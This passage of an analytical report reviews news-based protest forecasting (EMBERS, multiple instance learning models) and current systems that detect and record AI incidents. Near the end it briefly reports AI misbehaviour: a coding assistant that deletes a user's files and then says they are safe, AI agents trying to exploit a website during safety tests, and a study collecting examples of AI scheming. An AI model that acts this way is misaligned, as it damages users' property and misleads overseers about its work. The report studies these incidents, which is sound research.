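In March 2015, about a million Brazilians demanded the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. This time EMBERS picked up the beginning but missed the sudden rise in the number of protests, because the team had switched to a new program for recognising dates. The program did not support Portuguese, so the team had translated its Spanish rules. An article of 1 February said that demonstrators would return "em catorze dias" (in fourteen days), but the program did not recognise this as a date, so the planned-protest model could not use it. After language experts helped correct the rules, the program read the phrase as 15 February.

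EMBERS badly underestimated the number of protests in Mexico on 1 December 2014 because it did not recognise #1Dmx, the hashtag organisers used for the date on Twitter. Protests over 43 missing students had gone on for weeks, and organisers chose 1 December because President Peña Nieto had taken office on that day two years earlier. EMBERS did forecast a nationwide protest for that day, but it could not identify which cities would take part, so it predicted too few events.

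People had publicly announced the 2014 and 2015 protests, but the software failed to read the announcements. Such faults are fairly easy to fix once someone notices them, though EMBERS had been running for more than two years by then. The start of the June 2013 protests is a more serious problem because better date recognition would not have helped.

### Known and unknown causes and timing

Muthiah and colleagues sort events by whether the cause and the timing are known beforehand.

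| | Cause known | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing known** | Planned protests | Recurring protests |
| **Timing unknown** | Spontaneous protests | "Black swan" events |

Most of the largest protests are planned, and EMBERS could forecast planned protests accurately from announcements. Recurring protests take place on a regular schedule. For example, mothers gather in the same square on the same weekday over children who disappeared under the dictatorships in Argentina and Chile. The cause of these protests is known, so they fit the grid poorly, but they are easy to forecast.

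A spontaneous protest happens when something sets off people who have been angry for a long time. The standard example is the 2013 protests over bus fares. A forecaster may know about the anger but not which price rise or video of police violence will bring people onto the streets, and most such events don't lead to protests. Muthiah and colleagues say that better models of precursors are needed here. They are pessimistic about forecasting black swans, rare events that nobody foresees, such as the sudden rise of the Islamic State group, but they think models should be able to forecast how such a movement develops once it has begun.

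Most AI incidents, which nobody announces in advance, belong in the bottom row, where EMBERS was weakest.

### Use and abuse by governments

Governments could use protest forecasts to address grievances or to suppress protests. Muthiah and colleagues emphasise the first use. They argue that governments can learn from protests which issues people care about enough to make sacrifices, and that elections and polls are poor ways to learn this. A government that learned of a grievance early could respond before anyone had to protest, which would avoid lost working hours and lower the risk of violence.

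They accept that both democratic and non-democratic governments could abuse such systems. Their answer is building transparent and accountable institutions, "not outlawing science". They also argue that forecasts might do some good in dictatorships, because rulers there often don't know what citizens really think, and some might negotiate a transition to democracy if they did.

This last argument is speculative, and a forecast is at least as useful for repression. An alert gives the city, the date and the type of people involved, which is what a police force would need to block a march. The Caracas summary also named the opposition leader Leopoldo López as one of the "major players". A later paper on the same method, *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* (Shukla and Sanghvi, 2025), presents protest forecasts for India as a way to help officials maintain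 law and order.

### Protest and conflict forecasting in 2025 and 2026

EMBERS forecast protests by city and day. Two large public systems running today instead forecast armed violence over longer periods. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs one of them, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), with Uppsala University. VIEWS publishes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead, and for 2026 it estimated 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan. The other is CAST, run by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes weekly forecasts of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each province for the next six four-week periods. CAST uses protests as an input but doesn't forecast them.

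Protests may be harder to forecast than armed conflict. *When the Levee Breaks* combined slow-moving factors, such as geography and economic development, with recent political events, and its models still predicted armed conflict significantly better than unarmed conflict.

Armed conflict tends to continue where it is already under way, which makes it much easier to forecast. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) used only past patterns of conflict to forecast up to 36 months ahead, and only the best combination of VIEWS models did slightly better. The paper's model had an AUC of 0.93, meaning it had a 93% chance of ranking a randomly chosen case with conflict above one without, compared with 50% for guessing. But its average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall, was only 0.27. When conflict is rare, a model can rank cases very well and still raise many false alarms.

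Reliance on history can also lead to overprediction. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for small areas along the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 areas, and the paper's own model did so in 8. Only 7 areas actually had more than seven deaths. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the new model, but the VIEWS forecast looks much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths.

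News is most useful for spotting changes that history doesn't show. In *From newswire to nexus*, Croicu and von der Maase (2025) trained language models on news agency reports about the 25 most heavily covered pairs of warring parties to predict whether violence between each pair would rise, fall, stay level or be absent. One month ahead, the better models scored almost twice as high as a baseline that used the previous 12 months. The advantage shrank at three months and nearly disappeared at six. A much larger model, Mistral 7B, did worse than the baseline, although the researchers lacked the computing power to tune it properly. The choice of heavily covered conflicts matters because a forecaster who relies on news will have far less information about other conflicts.

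*AI for Social Risk Forecasting and Explanation* (Mahony, Vemuru and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial models that also use economic and climate data predicted conflict with 63% to 76% accuracy. Accuracy alone is hard to interpret, because a model that always predicts peace will be right 76% of the time if 76% of cases are peaceful.

Shukla and Sanghvi also continued the planned-protest approach, using articles that Indian newspapers published in early 2017. Their software learned local words for protests, such as "bandh" and "dharna", from the articles. Of the articles it selected, 85% were relevant, and it found 69.5% of all the relevant articles. Shukla and Sanghvi did not check whether the protests it forecast took place.

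*From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026), a study of Bolivia, comes closer to a full test. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti forecast whether protesters would block any of six main roads on each of the next seven days. They used headlines from a Bolivian news aggregator but took the outcomes from official road records, so the outcome data did not depend on the press. For each of 1,762 days, they trained the models only on earlier data.

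Headlines alone were close to useless, with an AUC between 0.44 and 0.51 at most lead times. They helped when combined with a model of weekly and yearly patterns. One day ahead, the combined system caught 78% of roadblock days, and 51% of its alerts were right. That is a modest gain, since protesters blocked a road on about 40% of days, so an alert every day would have been right that often. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti chose the alert threshold on the same days they used to measure the results, which probably inflates the figures somewhat. With a higher threshold, precision rose to 66% but recall fell to 20%.

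A standard statistical model that used only the dates of past roadblocks ranked the days better than the combined system, with an AUC of 0.704 against 0.677 one day ahead and 0.606 against 0.578 seven days ahead. The combined system gave more accurate probabilities, which matter to a haulage company deciding whether to reroute its lorries. The combined system's language models were small and were given only headlines, so a current model with the full articles might well extract more. For now, though, this system, the closest recent counterpart to EMBERS, gets much of its skill from the dates of past roadblocks.

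## How multiple instance learning ranks candidate precursors

EMBERS worked best when organisers announced a protest, because the announcement both triggered the alert and explained it. Before other protests, the only signs may be ordinary articles about wages, prices or court cases. Ning and colleagues designed their 2016 model to identify those articles.

The main obstacle was that nobody had labeled the articles as relevant or irrelevant. The researchers knew only which ten days of coverage came before each protest. To label the articles by hand, a reader would have had to judge each one against every protest in the following ten days. The Mexican news alone averaged 71 articles a day over 619 days, about 44,000 in all, and Mexico had more than 2,000 protests in two years.

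A crude way around this is to give every article the label of its period. A football report then counts as a sign of protest if it appeared in the week before one. Multiple instance learning (MIL) avoids this by training on labeled groups of items without needing a label for each item. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, give an example from medicine, where one malignant cell is enough to show that a patient has cancer. In this standard form of MIL, a group (or bag) is positive if and only if it contains at least one positive item (or instance). Every item in a negative bag is therefore negative, but the label of a positive bag doesn't show which of its items are positive.

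Protest news doesn't fit the standard form well, because newspapers also print worrying articles in quiet weeks. Ning and colleagues used a looser version with an extra level, which they call nested MIL. Each article is an instance, each day's articles form a bag, and the bags from a run of days form a super-bag. Only the super-bag has a label, which is +1 if a protest followed and −1 if not.

### Scoring articles, days and runs

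Software first turns each article into a list of 300 numbers, *x*, using doc2vec, a method that gives similar lists to articles with similar wording. The model has a matching list of 300 weights, *w*. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results to get *w*·*x*, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*·*x*))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives 0.95 and a sum of −3 gives 0.05. The score for a day is the mean of its article scores, and the score for the super-bag, *P*, is the mean of its day scores. An article therefore counts for more on days with fewer articles. For example, one of ten articles on a Sunday has about seven times the influence of one of 71 on a weekday.

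Training adjusts the weights to make *P* high before protests and low in quiet periods. If *P* is too low for a run that led to a protest, training raises the scores of all the articles in that run. If *P* is too high for a quiet run, it lowers them all. Football reports appear in both kinds of run, so the increases and decreases roughly cancel out. If articles about teachers' pay appear mostly before protests, their scores rise overall. The model can therefore score single articles without being trained on labels for them. It will also give higher scores to anything that is more common before protests than in quiet periods, whatever the reason.

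The quantity that training minimises, the loss, has four parts:

*J* = *β* × (mean of *f*) + (mean of *g*) + (mean of *h*) + *λR*

- *f* is the forecast error. It equals −log *P* if a protest followed and −log(1 − *P*) if none did. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.22 if a protest followed and 1.61 if it didn't.
- *g* is the squared difference between the scores of consecutive days, (*P*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ₋₁)². It penalises sudden jumps, on the assumption that most protests build up gradually.
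- *h* applies to single articles and equals max(0, *m*₀ − sgn(*p* − *p*₀) *w*·*x*), where sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. It penalises articles whose scores are close to the borderline *p*₀.
- *R* penalises large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit accidents in the training data.

Ning and colleagues set *β* to 3, *λ* to 0.05, and both *m*₀ and *p*₀ to 0.5. With those settings, *h* penalises any article that scores between about 0.38 and 0.62 and pushes its score further towards whichever side of 0.5 it is already on. This makes the scores look more decisive but adds no evidence about whether an article matters, because only *f* uses the record of protests. A clear gap between high-scoring and low-scoring articles is therefore partly a product of the design.

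The paper also tests two variants. One multiplies *g* by the similarity between the two days' articles, so the score can jump when the news changes abruptly. The other has a separate set of weights for each day of the run, so the same article can score differently one day before a protest and five days before. For a ten-day run, this flexibility requires learning 3,000 weights instead of 300.

To list candidate precursors, the program goes through each day of a run that led to a protest, keeps the articles that score above a threshold *τ*, and sorts them from highest to lowest. An analyst then reads from the top. Ning and colleagues set *τ* to 0.7 in their checks.

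### One decisive article among 71

Using the mean has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose that on a typical day in Mexico, with 71 articles, one article scores 0.95 and the other 70 score 0.05. The mean is (0.95 + 70 × 0.05) / 71, or about 0.06, compared with 0.05 without the high-scoring article.

An older rule, noisy-OR, treats each article as an independent sign that a protest is coming. It multiplies the probabilities that each article is not a sign and subtracts the product from 1. A simpler rule uses only the day's highest article score.

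| Rule | One article at 0.95, 70 at 0.05 | All 71 at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| Highest score | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Under noisy-OR, one high-scoring article is enough to give a day a high score. But a day with 71 articles also scores close to 1 when none of them stands out, because their small probabilities combine into a large one. Such a day would score below 0.5 only if each article scored below about 0.01.

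Taking the mean assumes that the signal is spread over much of the coverage. In this example, 36 of the 71 articles would have to score 0.95 before the day's score passed 0.5. That may suit a national dispute that fills the papers for a week, but not a single report of a local grievance. Taking the highest score assumes that one article is enough. It handles both days in the table sensibly, but a single mistake by the article scorer can decide the result.

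Under the mean, the decisive article would still come first in the analyst's list, since the program ranks articles by their own scores. But it would be hard to train the model to give that article a score of 0.95. Over a ten-day run with 71 articles a day, raising one article's score from 0.05 to 0.95 changes *P* by about 0.001, so scoring it correctly barely improves the model's fit to the training data. This matters for AI incidents, where the early sign might well be one story in a local paper.

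### The 2016 results

For each protest in the GSR, Ning and colleagues collected the news from up to ten days beforehand. For negative examples, they used five-day periods without a recorded protest. They excluded from the training data the articles that the GSR cited for each protest. They then used 3-fold cross-validation, splitting the cases into three parts, training on two and testing on the third, and rotating until each part had served as the test set.

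The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for forecasts one day ahead.

| Model | Argentina | Brazil | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run's label copied to every article (SVM) | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Most extreme article decides (MI-SVM) | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Noisy-OR, all days in one bag | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mean, all days in one bag | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Similar articles get similar labels (GICF) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
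| Nested MIL, basic | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Nested MIL, jumps allowed | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Nested MIL, weights for each day | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The basic nested model beat every older method in all three countries, though in Brazil its lead over the best of them was smaller than the variation between runs. Its two variants performed about the same. MI-SVM, which relies on a single article, came fairly close to it in Argentina and Mexico, so the forecasts there may not have needed broad coverage of an issue.

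Ning and colleagues explain that Noisy-OR did badly because, as the example suggests, it forces most articles in a positive run towards a score of 1, although only some of them can be signs of a protest. A model that forecast a protest every time would have an F1 of 0.67 if half the cases were protests. Noisy-OR scored almost exactly that in Brazil and Mexico, with an accuracy of about 50%, so it was probably forecasting a protest almost every time. The nested model's F1 in Brazil was hardly higher, at 0.69, but its accuracy was much better, at 72%.

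The nested model did about as well several days ahead as it did one day ahead. These are its F1 scores when it used five days of news:

| Days ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Brazil | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Mexico | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Ning and colleagues explain this by noting that people often plan protests days in advance and that unrest unfolds as a series of actions. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that the model mainly recognised troubled periods, such as the months of a national teachers' dispute. In that case, it would do equally well at any of these lead times, and its top articles would be typical of the period rather than signs of a particular protest.

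### Did the model find precursors?

The F1 scores measure only the forecasts. Ning and colleagues had no list of true precursors to judge the articles against, so they relied on indirect checks.

Articles scored higher in the runs before protests than in quiet runs. This is weak evidence because training pushes scores up before protests and down in quiet runs. Articles scoring above 0.7 also shared more vocabulary, on average, with the GSR's newspaper report of the protest that followed than other articles did, and they tended to mention more of the same people, places and organisations.

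An article that resembles the later report is on the same topic, but it may not be a precursor. Suppose teachers march on Monday and again on Friday. The article most similar to Friday's report will probably be Tuesday's account of Monday's march. A report that the government had frozen teachers' pay would share fewer words with Friday's report, even if the pay freeze caused the marches. The check would therefore score a model higher for retrieving old protest coverage than for finding the cause.

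The case studies have the same problem. For a protest by police in Argentina over pay, the model's candidates were earlier pay demands by police in Córdoba, clashes between police and gendarmes in Catamarca, the government's decision to send in troops, and a call for a strike the day before. For the long series of Mexican protests over the 43 missing students, the candidates included earlier marches for the same students. These articles mostly describe earlier stages of a dispute that was already in the papers, though they tell a coherent story and an analyst might be glad to have them in one place. The strike call is the kind of announcement that the planned-protest model in EMBERS searches for.

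The case studies also start from protests that happened and look back, and it is easy to find a coherent story when the outcome is known. They don't show which precursors the model would have listed in a week when tensions rose but no protest followed. Those lists would waste an analyst's time.

The choice of runs probably made the test easier than real forecasting. A negative run had to be five days without a protest, while the ten days before a protest could contain several others. Mexico had more than 2,000 protests in two years, or nearly three a day, so such overlaps must have been common in the larger cities. A model could then do well by checking whether the articles mentioned a protest, which is closer to detection than to forecasting. Such a model would struggle most when one protest wasn't followed by another, but the test excluded those cases because a negative run couldn't include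 a protest.

The unequal lengths may also matter. A ten-day run contains about twice as many articles as a five-day run, which by itself raises the score under noisy-OR. Averaging removes this direct effect. But in the variant with separate weights for each day, if the model used more than five days of news, the weights for days six to ten would be trained only on positive examples.

The cross-validation may also have suffered from data leakage, in which a model is trained on information that a forecaster would not have. Two protests in the same city on consecutive days share up to nine of their ten days of news. If the folds were random rather than divided by date, one protest's articles could have been in the training set and the other's in the test set. The model would then have been trained on most of the test articles, with the correct label attached.

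Leakage has misled researchers in a closely related field, civil war prediction. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) surveyed work that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. They then re-examined civil war studies reporting that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. Every paper they checked that made this claim failed to reproduce because of leakage. With the errors corrected, the complex models were not substantively better than decades-old logistic regression models. The nested model's scores may still be right, but a test on dates later than its training data would be far more convincing. The Bolivian roadblock study used such a test and found headlines alone close to useless, although its models were not given full articles.

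Even an accurate score would measure only how much an article resembles those that tend to appear before protests, not whether the article helps cause them. For example, the top-ranked article before one Argentine protest was a commentary on poverty. Rising prices could have prompted both the commentary and the protest, in which case the protest would have happened without the article. A planned protest could also prompt the coverage, if newspapers write about a grievance because they know that a union is planning to march over it. An analyst who only wants a warning can still use such an article, but an official who wants to prevent the protest needs to know what would change the outcome, which the score doesn't show.

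### Learning from what is missing

Under the standard MIL assumption, only the presence of something can make a bag positive. Raff and Holt examined whether popular MIL models follow this rule or can also learn to treat the *absence* of something as a positive sign, a fault that can go unnoticed in ordinary accuracy figures.

The test is modelled on unit tests in software engineering, which check one property of a program at a time. It used artificial data. In training, every negative bag contained a marker that was very easy to recognise, and every positive bag contained one to four genuine signals that were slightly harder to recognise. In the test data, the marker appeared in the positive bags instead. This doesn't affect a model that looks for the genuine signals, but a model that has learned "no marker means positive" will get its answers backwards.

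Raff and Holt trained each of seven neural networks on 100,000 bags and tested it on 10,000. Four popular designs, including an attention-based one and a transformer-based one, ranked the training bags perfectly, with an AUC of 1. On the test bags their AUC was 0, meaning they ranked every negative bag above every positive one. A fifth popular design, a Hopfield network, learned almost nothing, which Raff and Holt also count as a failure. Only mi-Net and CausalMIL passed. mi-Net, an older design, scores each item separately and takes the highest score. CausalMIL is a recent design with a similar rule.

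Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is sound. A method that deliberately ignores the MIL assumption also passed, with an AUC of 0.998. mi-Net failed a harder test in which a bag was positive only if it contained two different signals. Protests may often follow that pattern, with a long-standing grievance and then a triggering event.

Raff and Holt did not test the nested model, but it averages article scores, so it could learn the same shortcut. Suppose that quiet periods often fall around Christmas and Easter, when the papers are full of holiday coverage. The model could give holiday articles a score of 0.05 and all other articles 0.6. A day with no holiday coverage would score 0.6, and a day that was half holiday coverage would score about 0.33. The forecasts might be quite good, since fewer people protest at Christmas. But the list of candidate precursors would be worthless, because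 with a threshold of 0.5 it would contain every article that wasn't about a holiday. The forecast would depend on the absence of holiday coverage, which an analyst could not see from any article in the list.

Whether a protest model should follow the standard assumption is debatable. An article reporting that a union has settled its dispute is good evidence that no strike is coming, but a strict MIL model would have to ignore it. Letting such articles lower the score makes sense for forecasting. Before using the model to find precursors, it would help to run a test like Raff and Holt's to learn whether its high scores depend on what the articles contain.

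### Nearby cities and sparse data

The 2016 model learned one set of weights for a whole country and, to forecast protests in a city, used only news about that city. *STAPLE* (Ning, Tao and colleagues, 2018) gave each city its own weights but linked the weights of related cities. Its loss penalizes differences in weights between cities that are close together or have recently had similar events. Another penalty keeps every city's weights near the national average. The weights for a small city with few recorded protests can therefore come mostly from data on other cities.

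STAPLE's F1 was 16% to 35% higher than the nested model's in Afghanistan, Iran and Pakistan, and 5% to 15% higher in Colombia and Paraguay. Some of the largest gains were in smaller cities such as Qom and Kerman in Iran. These gains are encouraging for AI incidents, where every category has few examples, but the method only works if the categories have something in common.

The program also looks for candidate precursors in the news of related cities. Before a climate protest in Paris on 29 November 2015, it gave a score of 0.81 to a report that more than 10,000 people in Toulouse had marched for peace after the terrorist attacks in Paris. Most of the other candidates were about the coming UN climate summit. The day before the protest, it gave a score of 0.92 to an article about activists' plans to form a human chain in Paris that Sunday. The human chain article is a real warning, but it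 is also an announcement of the protest. The Toulouse march had a different cause and is connected with the climate protest mainly because the climate activists gathered near the site of one of the attacks.

The paper points out that a precursor need not resemble the event that follows it. But its main numerical check measures how many words the candidates share with the target article, and it treats more overlap than the nested model's as an improvement. The 2016 paper's problem with same-topic coverage therefore remains.

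### From lists of articles to graphs of words

A list of articles still takes time to read. *Learning Dynamic Context Graphs for Predicting Social Events* (Deng, Rangwala and Ning, 2019) replaces the list with a small diagram for each day. Each word is a point, and the program links two words if they appear in the same articles more often than expected by chance. A neural network passes information along these links and from one day to the next, then forecasts whether a protest will happen. Afterwards, the program picks out the words that contributed to the forecast and draws the links between them.

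One example is a protest by Thai rice farmers on 7 February 2014 against the government of Yingluck Shinawatra. The diagram for two days earlier linked "rice" to "discredit" and "discredit" to "Yingluck", when the news was about former commerce ministers suspected of improper rice deals. These links are a helpful summary of a real grievance. Others in the same series, such as "furious" to "defeat", are much harder to interpret, and an analyst would have to go back to the articles to learn what they meant.

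The paper also compares the new model with the nested model and with logistic regression on plain word counts. The table shows each model's F1 score, with protests from ICEWS as the outcomes.

| Model | Thailand | Egypt | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Nested MIL | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Dynamic graphs | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

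Logistic regression uses neither bags nor the order of the days, yet it beat nested MIL in Thailand and Egypt and was only slightly behind in India and Russia. Much of the nested model's forecasting skill may therefore come from the words in the news rather than from its structure. The graph model did best in all four countries, but the test had some of the same weaknesses as the one in 2016. Deng and colleagues counted a day as negative only if no protest had occurred on that day or in the three days before it, which again removes cases in which a protest occurs and nothing follows.

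Later models keep the daily graphs. *Dynamic Knowledge Graph based Multi-Event Forecasting* (Deng, Rangwala and Ning, 2020) adds the people and groups involved and forecasts several types of event at once. *DyGCL* (2024) uses daily graphs from several days to predict whether an event will happen the next day.

### Letting one article dominate the day

*Identifying geopolitical event precursors using attention-based LSTMs* (2022) addresses the problem with the mean using a neural network called EPIAL, which processes the words of each article in order and gives the article an attention score. Each score is the article's weight in the day's summary, and the scores for a day add up to 1. In the example with 71 articles, the decisive one could receive a weight of 0.9, whereas the mean would give it 1/71. EPIAL can also score short excerpts, so an analyst might only have to read a paragraph rather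 than a whole article.

Each day's attention scores must add up to 1, so they only compare articles from that day, which is a drawback for an analyst's queue. Some article ranks first even on a day when nothing of interest happens, and a day's only article always scores 1. An attention score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance that the article is a precursor, even though the paper describes the scores as probabilities of this kind.

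In tests on protests in Latin America and violence in Iraq and Syria, EPIAL or its simpler variant had the best F1 score on eight of nine datasets. The researchers shuffled the cases before splitting them into training and test sets, so here too neighbouring runs could have ended up in both sets. Unlike the nested model, EPIAL became less accurate in Brasília as lead time increased, as one would expect if it relied on news close to the event.

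The evidence for its precursors is again mostly examples. The researchers read the Spanish and Portuguese excerpts through Google Translate, had some help from an Arabic speaker with the others, and say the results need further validation. They also found higher scores before real events than in quiet periods, and suggest this is because the news before an event covers more specific topics.

### Attempts to find causes

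The models described so far all rely on correlation. *Causal Knowledge Guided Societal Event Forecasting* (Deng, Rangwala and Ning, 2021) tries to estimate causal effects by treating a sharp rise in one type of event, such as public appeals, as if it were a medical treatment. A city counts as treated if appeals rose by at least 50% from one period to the next. The effect is the difference between the city's chance of a protest with the rise and its chance without it.

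Only one of these two outcomes happens in a given city at a given time, so the model has to estimate the other. This estimate assumes that past events and the connections between cities contain enough information to stand in for hidden influences on both the appeals and the protest. It also assumes that a rise in appeals in one city doesn't affect protests in other cities, which is hard to accept because protests often spread from city to city.

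Deng, Rangwala and Ning (2022), in *Causality Enhanced Societal Event Forecasting With Heterogeneous Graph Learning*, looked for causes among news topics instead. Their method works in four steps:

1. Software sorts the words in a country's news into 50 or 60 topics.
2. For each topic, the program finds times and places where the topic was in the news, and matches each one with a time and place where it was not but where the earlier news made it about equally likely to appear.
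3. It compares how often protests followed in the two groups.
4. It keeps the topics for which the difference is statistically significant at the 99% level and gives them a special role in a graph model.

This improves on similarity to the later report because the comparison includes cases in which no protest followed. A topic that is equally common before protests and before quiet periods will drop out of the ranking, even if it sounds like a grievance. But matching can only account for differences that appear in the earlier news. If a union privately decides to march and then starts talking to journalists about pay, the pay topic will look like a cause of the march.

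Adding the causal topics improved forecasts only slightly, raising F1 from 0.816 to 0.839 in Thailand, from 0.678 to 0.700 in Afghanistan, from 0.895 to 0.899 in Egypt and from 0.854 to 0.860 in Russia. The training and test cases came from random splits, and the gains in Thailand and Afghanistan were about as large as the variation between runs. Even larger gains would not have proved that the topics were causes, since a symptom can be just as useful for prediction.

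The paper acknowledges that even human experts find it difficult to identify the true causal topics. Language models that score articles directly don't need to infer an article's label from what happened days later. But their scores also need checking, and none of these projects produced a list of confirmed precursors to check against.

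## How AI incidents are found and recorded now

Several organisations now use language models to identify which reports about AI describe an incident. Their systems classify each report separately. To do that in 2016, Ning and colleagues would have had to pay people to read tens of thousands of articles.

### An automatic monitor

The OECD's monitor gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor retrieves only events tagged with AI concepts, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. The OECD describes the rest of the procedure, in use since November 2024, as follows:

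1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards.
2. A larger model, GPT-4o, reads the remaining summaries and labels each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The same two models classify every article in the event, this time from its text. The most common label wins. If an event labelled as an incident has three articles and two of them come out as hazards, the event becomes a hazard.
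4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in the country, type of harm, severity and other fields. It works from three articles by highly ranked outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

The vote in step 3 protects against a single misread article, but many outlets reprint the same agency story, so five matching votes may all come from one report.

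The program keeps adding articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to form a separate event. An investigation published two months after an accident could therefore be counted as a new incident, much as GDELT counted anniversary articles as new protests.

The OECD gives two figures for the monitor's output, 10 and 30 incidents or hazards a day, and the running total supports the higher one. The total was about 17,048 when the newest entry was from 16 September 2026, and about 19,027 when the newest was from 13 November. That is a rise of 34 a day, although some of it may come from older records that the OECD is reclassifying.

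Each entry comes with the labelling model's reasons for the label, which makes its mistakes easier to find. In the summer of 2026, somebody claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had replaced most of a company's software developers. In the explanation the OECD published, the labelling model described the information as "unverified and anonymous" but classed the event as an incident because the description linked AI to job losses. It had compared the story with the definition of an incident but had no way to find out whether the story was true.

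### A database with human editors

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database. The database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a submission form and a separate page for reviewing submissions. Editors then decide whether a report belongs to an existing incident or needs a new entry. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database also runs a leaderboard to encourage more submissions.

Many of the reports don't come from journalists. In mid-November 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed five recent ones, and four were notices from organisations involved:

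- The research group Epoch AI described how AI agents had tried to exploit its website during another organisation's safety tests.
- The Japanese city of Toyooka announced that a self-driving bus had hit a stone wall.
- Slovenia's medical chamber warned about an altered video of a surgeon.
- A New York medical school told patients that researchers had used their data without authorisation.

A monitor that reads only news outlets would have missed these unless a journalist picked them up.

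The editors also search for old cases. Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 covers 109 new entries, many of them about events from earlier years. During those months he searched news sources and fact-checking services in the Balkans and the rest of south-eastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. He added a 2023 fake video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić and several fake medical advertisements from 2024. Another entry concerns a 2022 sinus operation in which a navigation system allegedly gave faulty guidance.

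The next batch was similar, with only 41 of the first 122 entries that Atherton lists for May to July 2026 having an incident date in those three months. Someone who plotted the entries by creation date would see a wave of Balkan deepfakes in the spring of 2026, but much of it came from one editor working through a backlog. A forecasting project therefore needs each entry's incident date to identify which articles came before the event, and its creation date to identify what data a model could have used at the time.

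The database is growing faster than it was a year ago. Atherton counted 108 new entries for November 2025 to January 2026, and there were 148 for May to July. Entry numbers then rose from 1618 at the end of that batch to at least 1828 by mid-November, or about 60 a month.

### Grouping reports into incidents

RiskNet, a dataset from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, is an attempt to do this work with software on a much larger scale. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) started with English and Chinese news archives and added the reports from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. The table shows how many items remained after each stage.

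| Stage | Items |
|---|---|
| News items collected | 683 million |
| Related to AI | 5.35 million |
| About a risk from AI | 777,100 |
| About a specific event | 264,776 |
| Distinct incidents after grouping | 54,386 |

For most news articles, the program first searches the main keywords for any of more than 100 AI terms. This filter kept 96% of the articles in a test set of known incident reports. A language model then checks whether the article describes an AI risk and extracts details such as who was involved, what happened and which AI system played a part. An article counts as a report of a specific event if it names a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and either a time or a place; otherwise, it counts as discussion.

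The last stage identifies reports that describe the same incident. Comparing all 264,776 reports with one another would take too long, so for each report the program retrieves the 150 with the most similar text and the 150 with the most similar extracted details. A classifier then estimates whether the report and each retrieved one describe the same incident.

Zhang and colleagues let a report join a group only if it matches every report already there. They had first tried chaining matches, so that if A matched B and B matched C, all three belonged to one incident, but this merged more than 260,000 reports into a single incident. A few wrong matches are enough to join unrelated groups, and the classifier made many. On a test made up of difficult pairs, about half the pairs it matched were wrong.

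This rule worked well, though it tends to split single incidents into several groups. In a test on 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups. If it split the full dataset to the same degree, the 54,386 groups would represent about 40,000 incidents. The test used reports from the two curated repositories, but two thirds of RiskNet's event reports come from a single licensed collection of negative Chinese news about AI. The error may be larger or smaller for those reports.

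The program also misses some incidents at an earlier stage. Annotators checked 2,000 articles about AI and found 193 that reported a specific event. The language model identified 76% of these, and 90% of the articles it flagged did report a specific event. Zhang and colleagues chose this cautious setting because vague reports are hard to group.

That choice makes sense for recording incidents, but a forecaster might want the articles that RiskNet excludes. About 512,000 of the 777,100 risk reports are discussion, including expert commentary and debate, and some of these presumably warn about systems that later caused harm. RiskNet's rules would exclude an AI equivalent of the Argentine commentary on poverty.

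### Transcripts shared on X

News coverage is a poor source for some kinds of incident. If a coding assistant deletes a user's files and then reports that they are safe, newspapers are unlikely to write about it, but the user may post a screenshot. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such posts from X for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction.

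Their search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. It also had to contain either a word associated with scheming or an expression of shock or fear. The search was deliberately broad and returned a lot of irrelevant posts, nearly all of which were removed in later stages.

| Stage | Items |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
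| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
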